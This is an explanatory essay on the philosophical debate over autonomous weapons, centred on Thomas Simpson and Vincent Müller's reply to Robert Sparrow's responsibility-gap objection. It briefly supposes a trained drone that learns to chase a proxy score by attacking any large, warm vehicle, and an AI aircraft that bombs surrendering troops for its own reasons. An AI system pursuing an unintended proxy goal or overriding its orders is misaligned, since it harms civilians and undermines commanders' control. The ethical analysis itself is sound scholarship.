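# Thomas W. Simpson's argument that autonomous weapons can be morally permissible

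## Thomas Simpson and the objection he set out to answer

Thomas W. Simpson is a philosopher at the University of Oxford who works on trust, freedom and the ethics of military technology. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and his fellow philosopher Vincent C. Müller (2016) defend autonomous weapons, machines that pick and attack targets on their own. They argue that armed forces may use such machines if the weapons expose civilians to less risk than human soldiers would, and to as little risk as the technology allows. Most philosophers who had written on the question opposed the weapons, and the few who defended them appealed to the lives they might save. Simpson and Müller wanted a defence that did not rest on the number of lives saved, because the objection they took most seriously, which Robert Sparrow (2007) raised in *Killer Robots*, does not depend on how many people die.

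Between degrees at Cambridge, where he took his doctorate, Simpson served for five years as a Royal Marines officer in Northern Ireland, Baghdad and Afghanistan's Helmand Province. He is now Alfred Landecker Professor of Values and Public Policy at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, where he directs a programme on military leadership and judgment. He has given evidence to British parliamentary committees on drones and on autonomous weapons. His book *Trust: A Philosophical Study* came out in 2023, and his work on trust also bears on what soldiers and civilians could expect of armed machines. Müller, who now directs the Centre for Philosophy and AI Research at the University of Erlangen-Nürnberg, was a conscientious objector to German national service. The two men mention Simpson's military service and Müller's objection in their author notes to the Blavatnik School's *Killer Robots*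 (2014), a policy memo they wrote for a United Nations meeting on these weapons.

### Weapons, war and rights

In this debate, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. A simple kind has been in service for decades. Müller (2016), in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, gives the example of Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends warships by identifying and firing on incoming missiles, aircraft and boats according to criteria its operator sets in advance. It fires without human approval because no human could approve each shot in time. Armed drones such as the Predator are remotely operated rather than autonomous, because a pilot flies them from a distance and commanders decide on each attack.

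Simpson and Müller argue within just war theory, which takes a position between pacifism and the view that morality doesn't apply in war. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War* follows the traditional division of the subject into *jus ad bellum* and *jus in bello*. *Jus ad bellum* concerns whether going to war is justified, including whether there is a just cause and whether a less harmful course would achieve it. *Jus in bello* concerns conduct in the fighting. Soldiers must aim only at military targets, must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and must use the least harmful means that will achieve their objective. The dispute over autonomous weapons belongs mostly to *jus in bello*, because a state with an excellent reason to fight may still do wrong by the weapon it chooses.

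People ordinarily have a right not to be attacked, so killing in war needs a justification. The usual one is that some people have lost that right. Someone who attacks a stranger with a knife loses it, and the stranger may fight back. The attacker is then *liable to attack*. People have long disputed who is liable in war. The law treats all combatants as liable, whichever side they fight for. "Revisionist" philosophers, most famously Jeff McMahan, reply that a soldier who fights for a just cause has done nothing to lose his right. Simpson and Müller take no side. For simplicity, they treat combatants as liable and non-combatants as not, and let readers who disagree draw the line elsewhere.

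They also assume that a greater total benefit is not enough to override someone's rights. Suppose a commander could end a siege early, and save three hundred civilians, by shelling a house where ten others are sheltering. If only the number of lives mattered, he should fire. A *non-aggregative* view rejects that reasoning because the ten have done nothing to lose their right not to be killed, and the benefit to three hundred strangers does not justify killing any of them. Numbers can still matter on such a view. Judging whether an attack is proportionate means weighing harm against good, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, few people who take rights seriously would do this by adding up the casualties on each side. They would consider, among other things, whether the attacker intended a death or merely foresaw it.

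### Why saving lives does not settle the matter

The best-known case for autonomous weapons rests on casualties. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), expects robots will one day behave better in battle than soldiers do. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a target's identity is uncertain. It can have sensors sharper than human eyes and can combine reports from many sources faster than people can. It feels no fear or anger. It need not share the human tendency, under stress, to bend new information to fit existing beliefs, which may have contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot working alongside soldiers could also report their crimes.

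Arkin contrasts this with a 2006 survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq by the US Surgeon General's office. About one in ten said they had mistreated non-combatants, by hitting or kicking them or by needlessly damaging property. Seventeen per cent agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. Only 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant. The figures are strong evidence that the human standard is low, but they don't show that a machine can beat it. Arkin lists telling combatants from non-combatants among the problems his own research had yet to solve.

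Simpson and Müller take him to hold that the weapons are justified so long as fewer people die. This simplifies his view a little, since his stated aim is robots that follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, but the benefit he promises is indeed fewer civilian deaths and less property damage.

If Arkin is right about the benefit, robots might wrongly kill ten civilians where soldiers would have wrongly killed a hundred. An opponent objects that nobody can answer for those ten deaths, and that we owe it to each victim that somebody should. Pointing to the ninety survivors does not meet this objection. Arkin could say that ninety lives matter more than accountability for ten deaths, and plenty of people would agree, but he would then be rejecting the opponent's moral outlook rather than showing that it permits the weapons. Simpson and Müller share that outlook, so they need a reply that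 accepts its premises.

Arkin also lists as unsolved the problem of making clear who is responsible for a lethal machine on its mission. Sparrow claims that this problem has no just solution when the machine is sufficiently autonomous.

### Who should stand trial?

Sparrow, who teaches philosophy at Monash University in Australia, imagines an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made clear that they want to surrender. The machine has not malfunctioned. It understood the situation and acted for a reason, perhaps because guarding prisoners would have been too great a burden, or to frighten the troops looking on, or to avenge robots that the enemy had destroyed. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks who should be charged when a machine does it, and argues as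 follows.

1. A means of fighting is permissible only if someone can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. When a highly autonomous weapon kills wrongly, the candidates are its designer, the commander who sent it and the machine itself.
3. None of them can justly answer for the killing.
4. So it is wrong to use such weapons in war.

The first premise concerns moral and legal responsibility, rather than the merely causal kind that a falling rock can have for a death. Sparrow defends it mainly as a matter of respect. He argues that we treat our enemies like vermin if nobody has to answer for killing them, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. On practical grounds, he adds that a rule against attacking civilians has no force unless we can tell who broke it, and that without defendants the prosecution of war crimes would collapse, with dire effects on how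 armies fight. Arkin's numbers would be a fair reply to this last point, since it is about consequences. Sparrow accepts that nobody is to blame for some accidents in war, and counts these as regrettable failures to live up to the principle. But he forbids weapons whose nature makes it *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible, and he thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

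Sparrow gives two reasons for not blaming the designer, the most tempting of the three candidates, unless the design was careless. First, the makers may have warned the buyers that the system sometimes attacks the wrong target, in which case whoever sends it into battle anyway takes over the responsibility. The second and stronger reason is that the engineers set out to build something that learns from experience and makes choices they did not program. The better they succeed, the less they can predict or control what it does. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

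Armed forces prefer to hold the commander responsible, as with artillery, where the officer who orders a barrage answers for shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this model for the weapons of 2007 but thinks it fails for more autonomous ones. Their advocates say these machines will choose targets, and choose well, so an officer's orders would influence the choice without determining it. Simpson and Müller explain this by comparing the machine to a subordinate. An officer answers for what happens when soldiers obey her, but not for what they do in defiance of her orders.

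This is the weakest step in Sparrow's argument. It requires that the machine *could* have attacked something else in a stronger sense than a shell could have landed elsewhere, and he concedes that the nature of this "could" remains somewhat mysterious.

The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. For Sparrow, being responsible means being a fit object of blame and therefore of punishment, and punishment requires that the offender suffer. An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or scrap it, but none of this would punish the robot unless its suffering moved us to sympathy and we would owe it amends if we found it was innocent. Sparrow believes that no machine will ever meet this standard. If one did, its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, so there would be no point in sending it to war. Simpson and Müller say that there would then be no "moral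 saving" in risking machines instead of people.

Sparrow does not deny that an army can decree that the commanding officer will answer for the machine. But the army would then be punishing officers for acts they could not control, which is unjust to them, while holding nobody responsible is unjust to the victims.

Sparrow thinks armies could avoid this problem for some years by having a human approve every attack. He doubts that the rule would last, because combat is speeding up beyond human reaction times, enemies can jam the link between weapon and operator, and weapons that need permission to fire will be at a disadvantage against weapons that do not. Human approval also does not remove the problem altogether. A fighter pilot may fire on a target because a computer has marked it as hostile, and if the computer was wrong, it is again unclear who is responsible for the mistake.

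### Too autonomous to control, not autonomous enough to blame

Sparrow explains how a machine could have enough autonomy to free its commander from responsibility but too little to bear any itself by saying that autonomy comes in degrees. When something has little or no autonomy, whoever sets it going is responsible for the result. Full moral agents are responsible for their own actions. Between these is a grey area, without sharp boundaries, for beings that act on ends of their own without understanding the moral significance of what they do.

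Sparrow uses child soldiers as an example. A commander who sends a child to kill a particular man may be more likely to succeed than one who drops a bomb from a great height, but the child can choose to do something else. Children do not understand enough to deserve punishment, and the adults who give them orders do not fully control them. When child armies fight, Sparrow writes, no one is in control, and civilians die without anyone being responsible for their deaths. He finds it easy to imagine robots becoming autonomous enough that no one fully controls them, but hard to imagine them developing the understanding needed to deserve punishment.

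The objection therefore applies to fewer weapons than the title *Killer Robots* suggests. Phalanx selects and attacks targets unaided, but it has no ends of its own, and Sparrow accepts that a commander can be held responsible for such a weapon. People who build military robots often use "autonomy" in a similarly modest sense. Arkin, for example, says in another essay that he does not use the word in the philosopher's sense, which involves free will. Sparrow is objecting to machines whose autonomy is much closer to the philosopher's sense.

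An earlier version of the problem assumes less about the machine. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. A manufacturer transfers control of a machine, and responsibility for it, to the operator by supplying a manual that describes what the machine will do. This doesn't work for a machine that keeps learning after delivery, because nobody can write down in advance what it will do. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that learns the building's traffic by trial and error. One day it strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, he misses a meeting, and the delay costs a great deal of money. Errors are unavoidable in a system that learns this way. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible in the long run, but it could not have foreseen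 or prevented this particular failure.

Nobody would say the lift has purposes of its own, but Matthias thinks a responsibility gap arises once people can no longer predict and control what a machine does. Sparrow thinks the machine must also act for its own reasons, since artillery is unpredictable too and the officer still answers for it. Matthias thinks that modern societies cannot do without learning machines and that law and moral practice will have to find a way to deal with the gap, whereas Sparrow thinks that armies must not use the weapons.

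Campaigners took up Sparrow's argument, including Human Rights Watch in its 2012 case against killer robots, and Simpson and Müller set out to defeat it. They concede that some killings fall into his grey area but deny that killings by autonomous weapons do. They argue that people who arm and send out an agent unfit to be trusted with a weapon are responsible for what it does. They do, however, accept a different gap, in blame. Just as a sound bridge may collapse in a flood so rare that nobody had a duty to build for it, a weapon as reliable as morality requires may still occasionally kill a civilian without anyone deserving blame. The reliability morality requires depends on what risks an army may fairly impose on people who never agreed to bear them, which Simpson and Müller consider the deciding question.

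## Who is to blame when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person

Sparrow used child soldiers to show how a killing can leave nobody responsible. Simpson and Müller accept that this can happen when a child kills. In 1993 two British ten-year-olds abducted and murdered a toddler, James Bulger, after his mother looked away for a moment while shopping. If the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen the murder, nobody was fully responsible for it, because the boys were too young and no adult was at fault.

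Simpson and Müller argue that adults are responsible for the killings child soldiers carry out, because adults arm the children and lead them out to kill. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group active in Uganda and neighbouring countries, abducted children for decades to use as soldiers. Its leader, Joseph Kony, and the adult lieutenants who helped him are responsible for the killings those children carried out. Kony wanted unjust killings, but Simpson and Müller argue that people can also be responsible for harm nobody intended. An adult who gives a learner driver the car keys and lets her drive off alone is negligent, and is responsible if she hits someone, even if she was almost ready for her test. In the same way, a general or minister who sends a machine into battle is responsible if it kills the wrong person, even if it was almost capable of making moral decisions for itself.

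### What the comparison with learners implies

This gives Sparrow someone to hold responsible, but it creates a problem for defenders of the weapons. The adult is responsible for the learner's crash because he should not have let her drive alone. If generals are responsible for a nearly autonomous weapon's killings for the same reason, then they should not have deployed it, which is Sparrow's conclusion. Simpson and Müller do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from their example.

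An instructor in the passenger seat would make the learner's drive acceptable, but a weapon supervised that way would no longer be autonomous. Once a learner passes her test, she may drive alone and is responsible for her own mistakes. A machine that passed an equivalent test still could not be held responsible for anything, if Sparrow is right that nobody can punish a machine.

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) argues that commanders can be responsible without being negligent. An officer who is free not to deploy the machine controls whether anyone faces the risk of a wrongful attack, even though she does not control whom it attacks. He thinks this is enough control to help make her responsible. That would close Sparrow's responsibility gap, but it would not show whether the officer was right to take the risk.

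The positive case for autonomous weapons therefore rests on less autonomous machines. Simpson and Müller suggest that Sparrow's gap opens only when a machine can choose its own ends. A less autonomous machine may in effect weigh reasons, but its programmers have fixed its goals. For example, a drone might work out where to search for tanks and which to hit first, but be unable to decide to stop hunting them. Simpson and Müller would treat such a drone as an engineered product, like a bridge or a lift, and hold its makers and users responsible in the usual way.

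Weapons that learn are harder to classify. Matthias's lift learned, but its only purpose was ever to move people between floors, so on this test it is an ordinary product. A drone that gets better at finding tanks would be one too. But developers often train a system by rewarding it for a high score, and it may learn to raise the score in ways they never intended. Suppose the drone has learned to attack any large, warm vehicle, because nearly all the large, warm vehicles in its training were tanks. Its makers chose the score, but it is unclear whether they also chose the end it now pursues. Another difficulty is that a drone that keeps learning in the field is no longer the weapon the army tested.

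Simpson and Müller say their argument does not depend on exactly where the line falls, because some possible weapons are clearly on the safe side of it. This is true, but where it falls determines how many weapons they have defended.

### Bridges, floods and drugs

Simpson and Müller introduce a *tolerance level*, the degree of reliability a system has to meet, to assign blame for failures of engineered products. Setting it means weighing the system's value against the cost of building it and the harm its failures would cause. The level also depends on who would suffer from those failures, since they may not be the people who benefit.

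The tolerance level for a bridge might require it to stand for a hundred years, in temperatures from −20 to 50 degrees Celsius, under vehicles of up to five tons. If it collapses in those conditions, somebody is at fault. Perhaps the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, in which case the inspector who passed the work is probably responsible too. If someone drives a seven-ton truck across despite the signs, the driver is responsible. And if the engineer met a legal standard that was lower than morality requires, and had no reason to know this, the public is responsible.

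Now suppose the bridge falls in a once-in-300-years flood. A bridge strong enough to survive would have used money that could do more good elsewhere, so nobody had a duty to build one. Any deaths are tragic, but Simpson and Müller say no one is responsible for them, just as no one is responsible when lightning kills a walker.

One collapse is usually enough to show whether a bridge met its standard, but one bad result isn't enough to show whether a drug did. Mefloquine protects people against malaria but makes some of them hallucinate. Suppose it should do this to no more than one patient in 1,000. If a patient called Andy hallucinates, we can't tell from his case alone whether the drug meets that standard. We have to count how many other people took it and how many of them hallucinated.

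The drug also differs from the flood because somebody is responsible for what happened to Andy. The manufacturer sells a product that it knows will harm a few people, and it may owe Andy compensation. But if the drug is as safe as morality requires and worth having overall, the manufacturer is not to blame, because nobody deserves blame for not doing more than they had to. Simpson and Müller call this a "blameworthiness" gap, and they think autonomous weapons will create one too.

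Simpson and Müller use "inside the tolerance level" for everything the system is supposed to get right. This can confuse readers, because an engineer would normally say that a drug which harms one patient in 1,000 is "within tolerance". In Simpson and Müller's usage, a failure inside the level should not have happened and is someone's fault, while a failure outside it may be no one's fault, because nobody had a duty to prevent it.

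An autonomous weapon is more like the drug than the flood. Himmelreich does not count floods as responsibility gaps, because by his definition a gap requires an agent, however simple, that does something a human would be responsible for doing. The weapon picks out a person and attacks, and the army that sends it knows, as the drug's manufacturer does, that it will sometimes harm the wrong people.

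### One non-combatant for every hundred combatants

A civilian has a right not to be attacked, even when the weapon that kills her is very reliable. Simpson and Müller explain how killing her could still be permissible by using the philosopher Judith Thomson's distinction between *infringing* a right, which is acting against it permissibly, and *violating* it, which is acting against it wrongly. A driver who swerves through a neighbour's fence to avoid a child infringes the neighbour's property right, but a driver who does it for fun violates it. In Simpson and Müller's own example, a runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one. If the bystander may turn it, then doing so infringes that worker's right to life without violating it. Simpson and Müller hold that a killing in war is unjust only if it violates a right.

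Suppose morality allows a weapon to attack one non-combatant for every 100 combatants, a figure Simpson and Müller offer as an illustration rather than a recommendation. Governments must regulate the weapon, engineers must build it to that standard, and commanders may use it only in the conditions for which it was designed. If they all do so, and the weapon attacks 1,000 combatants and ten non-combatants, it has infringed the rights of the ten non-combatants, but nobody is to blame. This assumes that morality tolerates some failures, which an opponent would deny.

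If the weapon attacks 30 non-combatants instead of ten, someone is to blame for the extra 20. If an investigation finds that those 20 attacks took place in a town, although the government had licensed the weapon only for open desert, whoever sent it there is to blame. But if the weapon is simply less accurate than it should be, nothing distinguishes the 20 attacks that should not have happened from the ten that were morally permissible. The army can tell each family that a better weapon would probably have spared their relative, but not that this particular death was somebody's fault.

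Sparrow thinks relatives are owed an answer, and a figure for the whole campaign is a poor substitute for one. A better answer might be that whoever deployed the weapon wronged all 30 victims, because a weapon that falls short of the standard should not have been used. Simpson and Müller say that armies must not use such weapons, but they assign blame only for the killings inside the tolerance level.

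### Commanders who take advice from machines

In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making* (2024), Simpson applies this account to software that only advises a human commander. He argues that the commander is often not responsible for what she then orders.

His example is a 2016 match of the board game Go between AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game astonished the commentators. Fan Hui, the European champion, said that humans never play it because it is bad, and AlphaGo calculated the odds of a human choosing it at one in 10,000. The move proved decisive. Simpson calls this quality "unpredictable brilliance" and expects military software to have it too. In a series of simulated dogfights that an AI pilot won 5–0, the AI tended to shoot at its opponent head-on,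 which is so dangerous that human pilots are not allowed to try it in training.

Such a system might advise a commander to send a tank into a town where any officer would send infantry. It may have calculated that there are few enemy soldiers in the streets and that a tank can reach a vital bridge before the enemy finishes digging in, but the commander may be unable to see this reasoning. If she follows her own judgment, she can defend her decision by the accepted rules of her profession, but she gives up an advantage that might win the battle. If she follows the machine, she may be sending the crew to their deaths for nothing. She cannot judge the plan on its merits, because by those rules it is a bad plan. She can only go on how reliable the system has been in general.

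The people who developed the system and approved it for use are mainly responsible for establishing that it is reliable. Simpson concludes that a commander who uses it as they directed is not to blame when the plan fails and deserves no praise when it succeeds. He thinks this holds even when the machine recommends something she might have chosen anyway, and he expects it to end the long tradition of celebrating great generals. Responsibility moves to the officials and institutions that authorise and regulate the systems.

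Speed can have the same effect. Simpson imagines a ship's gun that must hit 1,000 incoming drones in five seconds and fires only while an operator holds down a button. Human approval of every shot is the safeguard Sparrow thought armies might rely on for some years, but this operator has no time to assess any of the targets. Simpson says an army that held her liable for mistakes would be exploiting her to protect itself.

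*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from the American defence studies centre DKI APCSS, puts more weight on the commander. According to the paper, AI systems can make decisions easier to trace because they record what information they used and which options they rejected. This record gives a court the evidence it needs to hold a commander to account. If Simpson is right, though, the record will often show only that the commander followed an approved system's advice in the approved way.

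Simpson goes further and says that commanders have a *duty* to follow the machine when their armed forces know that its plans achieve the mission better and at less risk. But it is hard to see how they would know this. Simpson himself points out that nobody can tell, even afterwards, whether the machine's plan was safer than the human one, because only one was tried. A drug company can compare thousands of patients who took a drug with thousands who did not. An army can test its software in exercises, but as Simpson says, exercises are not fought against the real enemy, who will also adapt. The people he transfers responsibility to may therefore have little better evidence than the commander had.

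The chapter also departs from the 2016 paper, in which Simpson and Müller allowed that nobody might be responsible for the bridge that fell in the flood. Simpson now says that some person or institution is *always* responsible for a killing by an autonomous weapon, although perhaps no one is to blame. The two claims are compatible if weapons are like drugs rather than like bridges in a flood. The later claim partly meets Sparrow's demand, because a defence ministry that accepts responsibility can explain a death to the victim's family and compensate them. But for Sparrow, a responsible party must be one whom we can fairly blame and punish.

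### Who decides what is reliable enough?

The most detailed criticism of the tolerance level comes from Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. They call Simpson and Müller "deflationists", people who think the responsibility gap is neither new nor a problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are unavoidable and acceptable, but doubt that Simpson and Müller have found a fair way to decide which ones.

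Their first objection is that the argument is close to circular. If we knew what counted as reasonable care in building and using an autonomous weapon, we could say who had failed to take it. But lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can set such a standard for AI, as we do for bridges. Courts usually ask what a defendant intended or could have foreseen, and these systems behave in ways that nobody foresaw. Manufacturers, programmers and users all influence how a system behaves, so no one has exclusive control. If the system is opaque, its designers may be unable to tell whether it treats people fairly.

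Simpson and Müller can reply that their conclusion is conditional. They want governments to license a weapon only after thorough testing, and if no test can show that it is reliable enough, it should not get a licence. This reply keeps the principle intact, but the harder it is to set and test a standard, the fewer weapons the principle will permit.

The second objection is that experts would end up setting the standard. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the phrase "as low as is technologically feasible" makes safety sound like a technical matter. Engineers might honestly believe they had done all anyone could expect, while a well-informed public would disagree. Courts have faced this problem in medicine, and have become less willing to let doctors alone decide what counts as negligent treatment, because professional opinion can be biased or serve the profession's interests.

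This objection partly misreads the phrase. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply it to the tolerance level, but that is a degree of reliability, which nobody wants to be as low as possible. Simpson and Müller apply it to r2, the risk of unjust death that enemy civilians face from a force with autonomous weapons. They also say that moral considerations help set the tolerance level, and they hold public authorities responsible for regulating the weapons and blameworthy if they fail to. Still, somebody has to judge how low the risk can go, and a government that lacks the expertise will ask engineers to make that judgment.

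Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also object that blame is only one part of responsibility. Public bodies owe citizens an explanation of what they do, which is difficult when private companies write the software and keep its workings secret. Engineers have what they call "active" responsibility, a duty to prevent harm and look for safer designs rather than merely meet current standards. The demand for the lowest feasible risk partly meets this duty, because it becomes stricter as technology improves, but it does not oblige anyone to improve the technology. Simpson and Müller offer less on public explanation. They require testing, inspection and licensing, but do not say how a government should justify its decisions to the people at risk, who in a foreign war cannot vote it out of office.

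Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want every such system to have at least one person responsible for it who understands its limits and knows they may have to answer for it. They say a commander with enough knowledge and training can be culpable if she knowingly deploys an unpredictable system and it unlawfully kills civilians. Simpson would usually excuse that commander if she had followed her instructions, and would ask instead whether those who approved the system were to blame.

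### Filling the gap in advance

Other philosophers want to ensure beforehand that someone will be responsible for what the machine does. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, compares autonomous machines with companies, which also act without being human. He would let them make high-stakes decisions only if their makers have built them to function as moral agents, or if a person or organisation has accepted liability for what they do. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, replies that the first condition asks too much of engineers, and that transferring liability works only if we already have good reasons to hold that person or organisation responsible.

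Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, side with List. They propose that doctors, hospitals and software companies voluntarily share responsibility for a diagnostic system's mistakes, even when none of them is to blame. They contrast this with Simpson and Müller, whom they describe as tolerating gaps when a technology's overall benefits are great enough. That view is closer to Arkin's than to Simpson and Müller's, because Simpson and Müller forbid a weapon that increases the risk to enemy civilians, whatever its other benefits.

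In the military case, some philosophers would have designers and officers accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does, knowing that it may go wrong. But they would permit this only with weapons not meant to kill, so their proposal does not help to justify the ones in dispute here. It also requires armies to hold these people to account, which they often fail to do. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and the Pentagon punished nobody. In a stricter army, officers might leave a weapon unused when it would have saved lives, because they would expect more blame for a disaster they caused than for one they failed to prevent.

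## How much risk autonomous weapons may impose on civilians

An army that sends machines in place of infantry no longer loses those soldiers, but when the machines make mistakes, they kill people in the other country. Simpson and Müller treat this transfer of danger as the main reason someone might demand a strict tolerance level that permits no wrongful attacks.

When country B uses autonomous weapons against country A, A's civilians have not agreed to face them and seem to gain nothing from them, and no payment could make up for losing their lives. People who cross a bridge, by contrast, choose to do so, expect to benefit, and accept its small risk along with the other risks of travel. Simpson and Müller offer a closer comparison using characters from *The Wind in the Willows*. In their example, only Toads own cars, while Rats, Badgers and Moles always walk. The walkers have not consented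 to the danger and gain nothing from the driving, so somebody is to blame whenever a car hits one of them. B's generals seem to be in much the same position as the Toads.

### Four ways to protect twenty million people

The objection draws on the philosopher James Lenman's *Precaution Thesis*. Under this principle, people who impose risk on others must take all reasonable precautions aimed at the safety of each person affected, not just at reducing total deaths. Lenman imagines 20 million people who each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 are expected to die, and compares two policies, E and F. Simpson and Müller add two more, G and H.

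| Policy | Risk of death for each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

F leads to nine fewer deaths than E, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die. They get nothing in return and could reasonably object, so the Precaution Thesis rules F out. Someone who wants a strict tolerance level thinks autonomous weapons are like F, because A's civilians face more danger so that B's soldiers face less.

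Simpson and Müller reply that the weapons work like G. B's soldiers correspond to the ten million people whose risk disappears, and A's civilians to the ten million whose risk falls but not to zero. Everyone is safer, though some gain more than others. H would share the gain equally, and the Precaution Thesis would require H if it were possible. They say it is not, because soldiers who stay at home are out of danger and civilians near the fighting are not. Rejecting G because its gains are unequal would mean refusing to make some people safer unless everyone could be made equally safe. By that reasoning, they point out, Oskar Schindler should not have rescued anyone from the Holocaust, since he could not rescue everyone.

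The argument depends on the claim that autonomous weapons lower the risk to civilians. Simpson and Müller compare that risk with the risk in the same war fought only by people, not with ordinary peacetime life, which is plainly safer than life in a country full of armed robots. They call the risk of unjust death that A's civilians face from an all-human force r1, and the risk they face from a force that includes autonomous weapons r2. If r2 is lower than r1, the civilians benefit. Similarly, if a council builds a dam above a valley where floods regularly drown people, the villagers face a new danger, that the dam will burst. They are still better off if that is less likely to drown them than the floods were.

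The comparison with the dam makes autonomous weapons look better than it should, because nobody causes the rain, whereas the army that offers civilians a lower risk in war is also the source of that risk. The comparison with r1 is still right if B would have fought anyway, because A's civilians would then have been invaded either way. But if B goes to war only because machines have made it cheap, A's civilians would otherwise have had peace, so they have gained nothing. Their position is closer to that of the million people in F.

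Simpson and Müller may also dismiss H too quickly. B could send a few soldiers close to the target to check who is there before the machine fires. The soldiers would face some danger, but the civilians would face less, which would bring the outcome nearer to H. Simpson and Müller reject the view that soldiers may *raise* the risk to enemy civilians to lower their own, but they leave open whether soldiers must accept danger to reduce the risk to civilians further below r1.

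### The two conditions

Simpson and Müller end up with two requirements, and the stricter one sets the tolerance level.

1. r2 must be lower than r1.
2. r2 must be as low as is technologically feasible.

Armies may use an autonomous weapon if it meets the first condition and engineers can't build one that attacks civilians less often. If engineers can build one that never attacks civilians, armies may use nothing worse. The law might reasonably be stricter than morality here. Simpson and Müller note that holding someone legally liable for every wrongful death, even when nobody deserves moral blame, could push manufacturers to build safer weapons.

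The definition of r1 and r2 needs a small repair because it is circular. On their account, a killing is unjust only if it violates the victim's right, and whether it does can depend on the tolerance level. But the tolerance level is supposed to depend on r1 and r2. The circularity disappears if r1 and r2 measure the chance that someone who is not liable to attack gets killed, whether or not the killing is permissible. That seems to be what they mean.

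Simpson and Müller present these only as necessary conditions. A weapon could satisfy both and still be wrong to use, for several possible reasons. It might make governments too ready to go to war, or let them fight without the public support that a mass army needs. Replacing soldiers with machines would also remove a check on unjust wars, which soldiers can hinder by refusing to fight. Living under the weapons might also do widespread psychological damage. Simpson and Müller call the first of these worries serious but set it aside as a separate matter. If the point about the dam is right, it is not separate, because a weapon that leads governments to start wars changes what we should compare r2 with.

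### When the average improves and some people lose

Every member of the risky group in policy G faces the same danger, but the danger to real civilians varies from person to person. Suppose a million civilians each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed by an all-human force, for a total of 100 expected deaths. With autonomous weapons, 900,000 of them face a 1 in 30,000 chance and the other 100,000 face a 1 in 5,000 chance. The expected deaths are then 30 in the first group and 20 in the second. Total expected deaths and average risk have both halved, but 100,000 people are now twice as likely to be killed.

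A weapon that targets large, hot vehicles, for example, would lower the risk to people on foot but raise it for farmers on tractors. The farmers could make the same complaint as Lenman's million.

Simpson and Müller treat the risk r2 as a single number for all of A's civilians. Given the principle they accept, they ought to require that it fall for everyone. "Everyone" could mean every group that the army can identify beforehand, but not every individual as things turn out, because any change in how a war is fought will kill some people who would otherwise have lived. Testers would then have to report results separately for farmers, lorry drivers and ambulance crews. A weapon that didn't lower the risk for one of these groups would have to be redesigned or banned from the places where that group works. This test is fair, but much harder to pass than one that only requires lowering the average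 risk.

### Safer attacks, and more of them

Suppose soldiers carry out 100 raids in a year, each with a 1 in 50 chance of killing a civilian. The expected number of civilian deaths is two. If machines halve the risk of each attack but are so cheap and safe for the army to use that it makes 500 attacks, the expected number is five.

*The UK Government's policy on the use of drones for targeted killing* (2015) is the transcript of a hearing of Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, where Simpson and Jennifer Gibson of the legal charity Reprieve gave evidence about remotely operated drones. Gibson accepted that drones are precise and could reduce civilian casualties. But she said the United States had carried out over 500 strikes in Pakistan and Yemen since 2009, often on poor intelligence, and that a precise weapon kills more civilians overall if it tempts a government into hundreds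 of mistaken attacks. An autonomous weapon working from the same intelligence would have the same problem.

An MP asked Simpson about the American general Stanley McChrystal's worry that drones lower the threshold for using lethal force. Simpson agreed that they do, but said the same is true of any weapon that gives one side an advantage, going back to the first tribesman who brought a bow to fight a man with a club. He thought the politicians who decide on war have to resist the temptation. That duty does belong to them, but his answer does little to reassure anyone who thinks they will give in.

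Simpson also told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that when he trained for Northern Ireland, soldiers had to file a report each time they fired a plastic baton round. Police there had fired one round in the year before he deployed. Later, during a burst of violence, they fired 450, which required 450 reports. His point was that carefully investigating every shot suits a quiet period but becomes unworkable in a busy one. This counts against his argument here, because if autonomous weapons multiply attacks, they may also reduce the scrutiny each attack gets.

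In *Written evidence from Professor Richard Ekins and Professor Thomas W Simpson*, sent to the same inquiry, Simpson and Ekins, an Oxford lawyer, consider how being safe affects the person who fires. They say that a drone operator in no danger may become trigger-happy or may take the time to judge better, and that only evidence can settle which. Lord Lisvane, who chaired a House of Lords committee on AI in weapons, suspected that autonomy makes matters worse in at least one respect. He told Airforce Technology that a machine might carry through an attack that pilots worried about being shot down would not.

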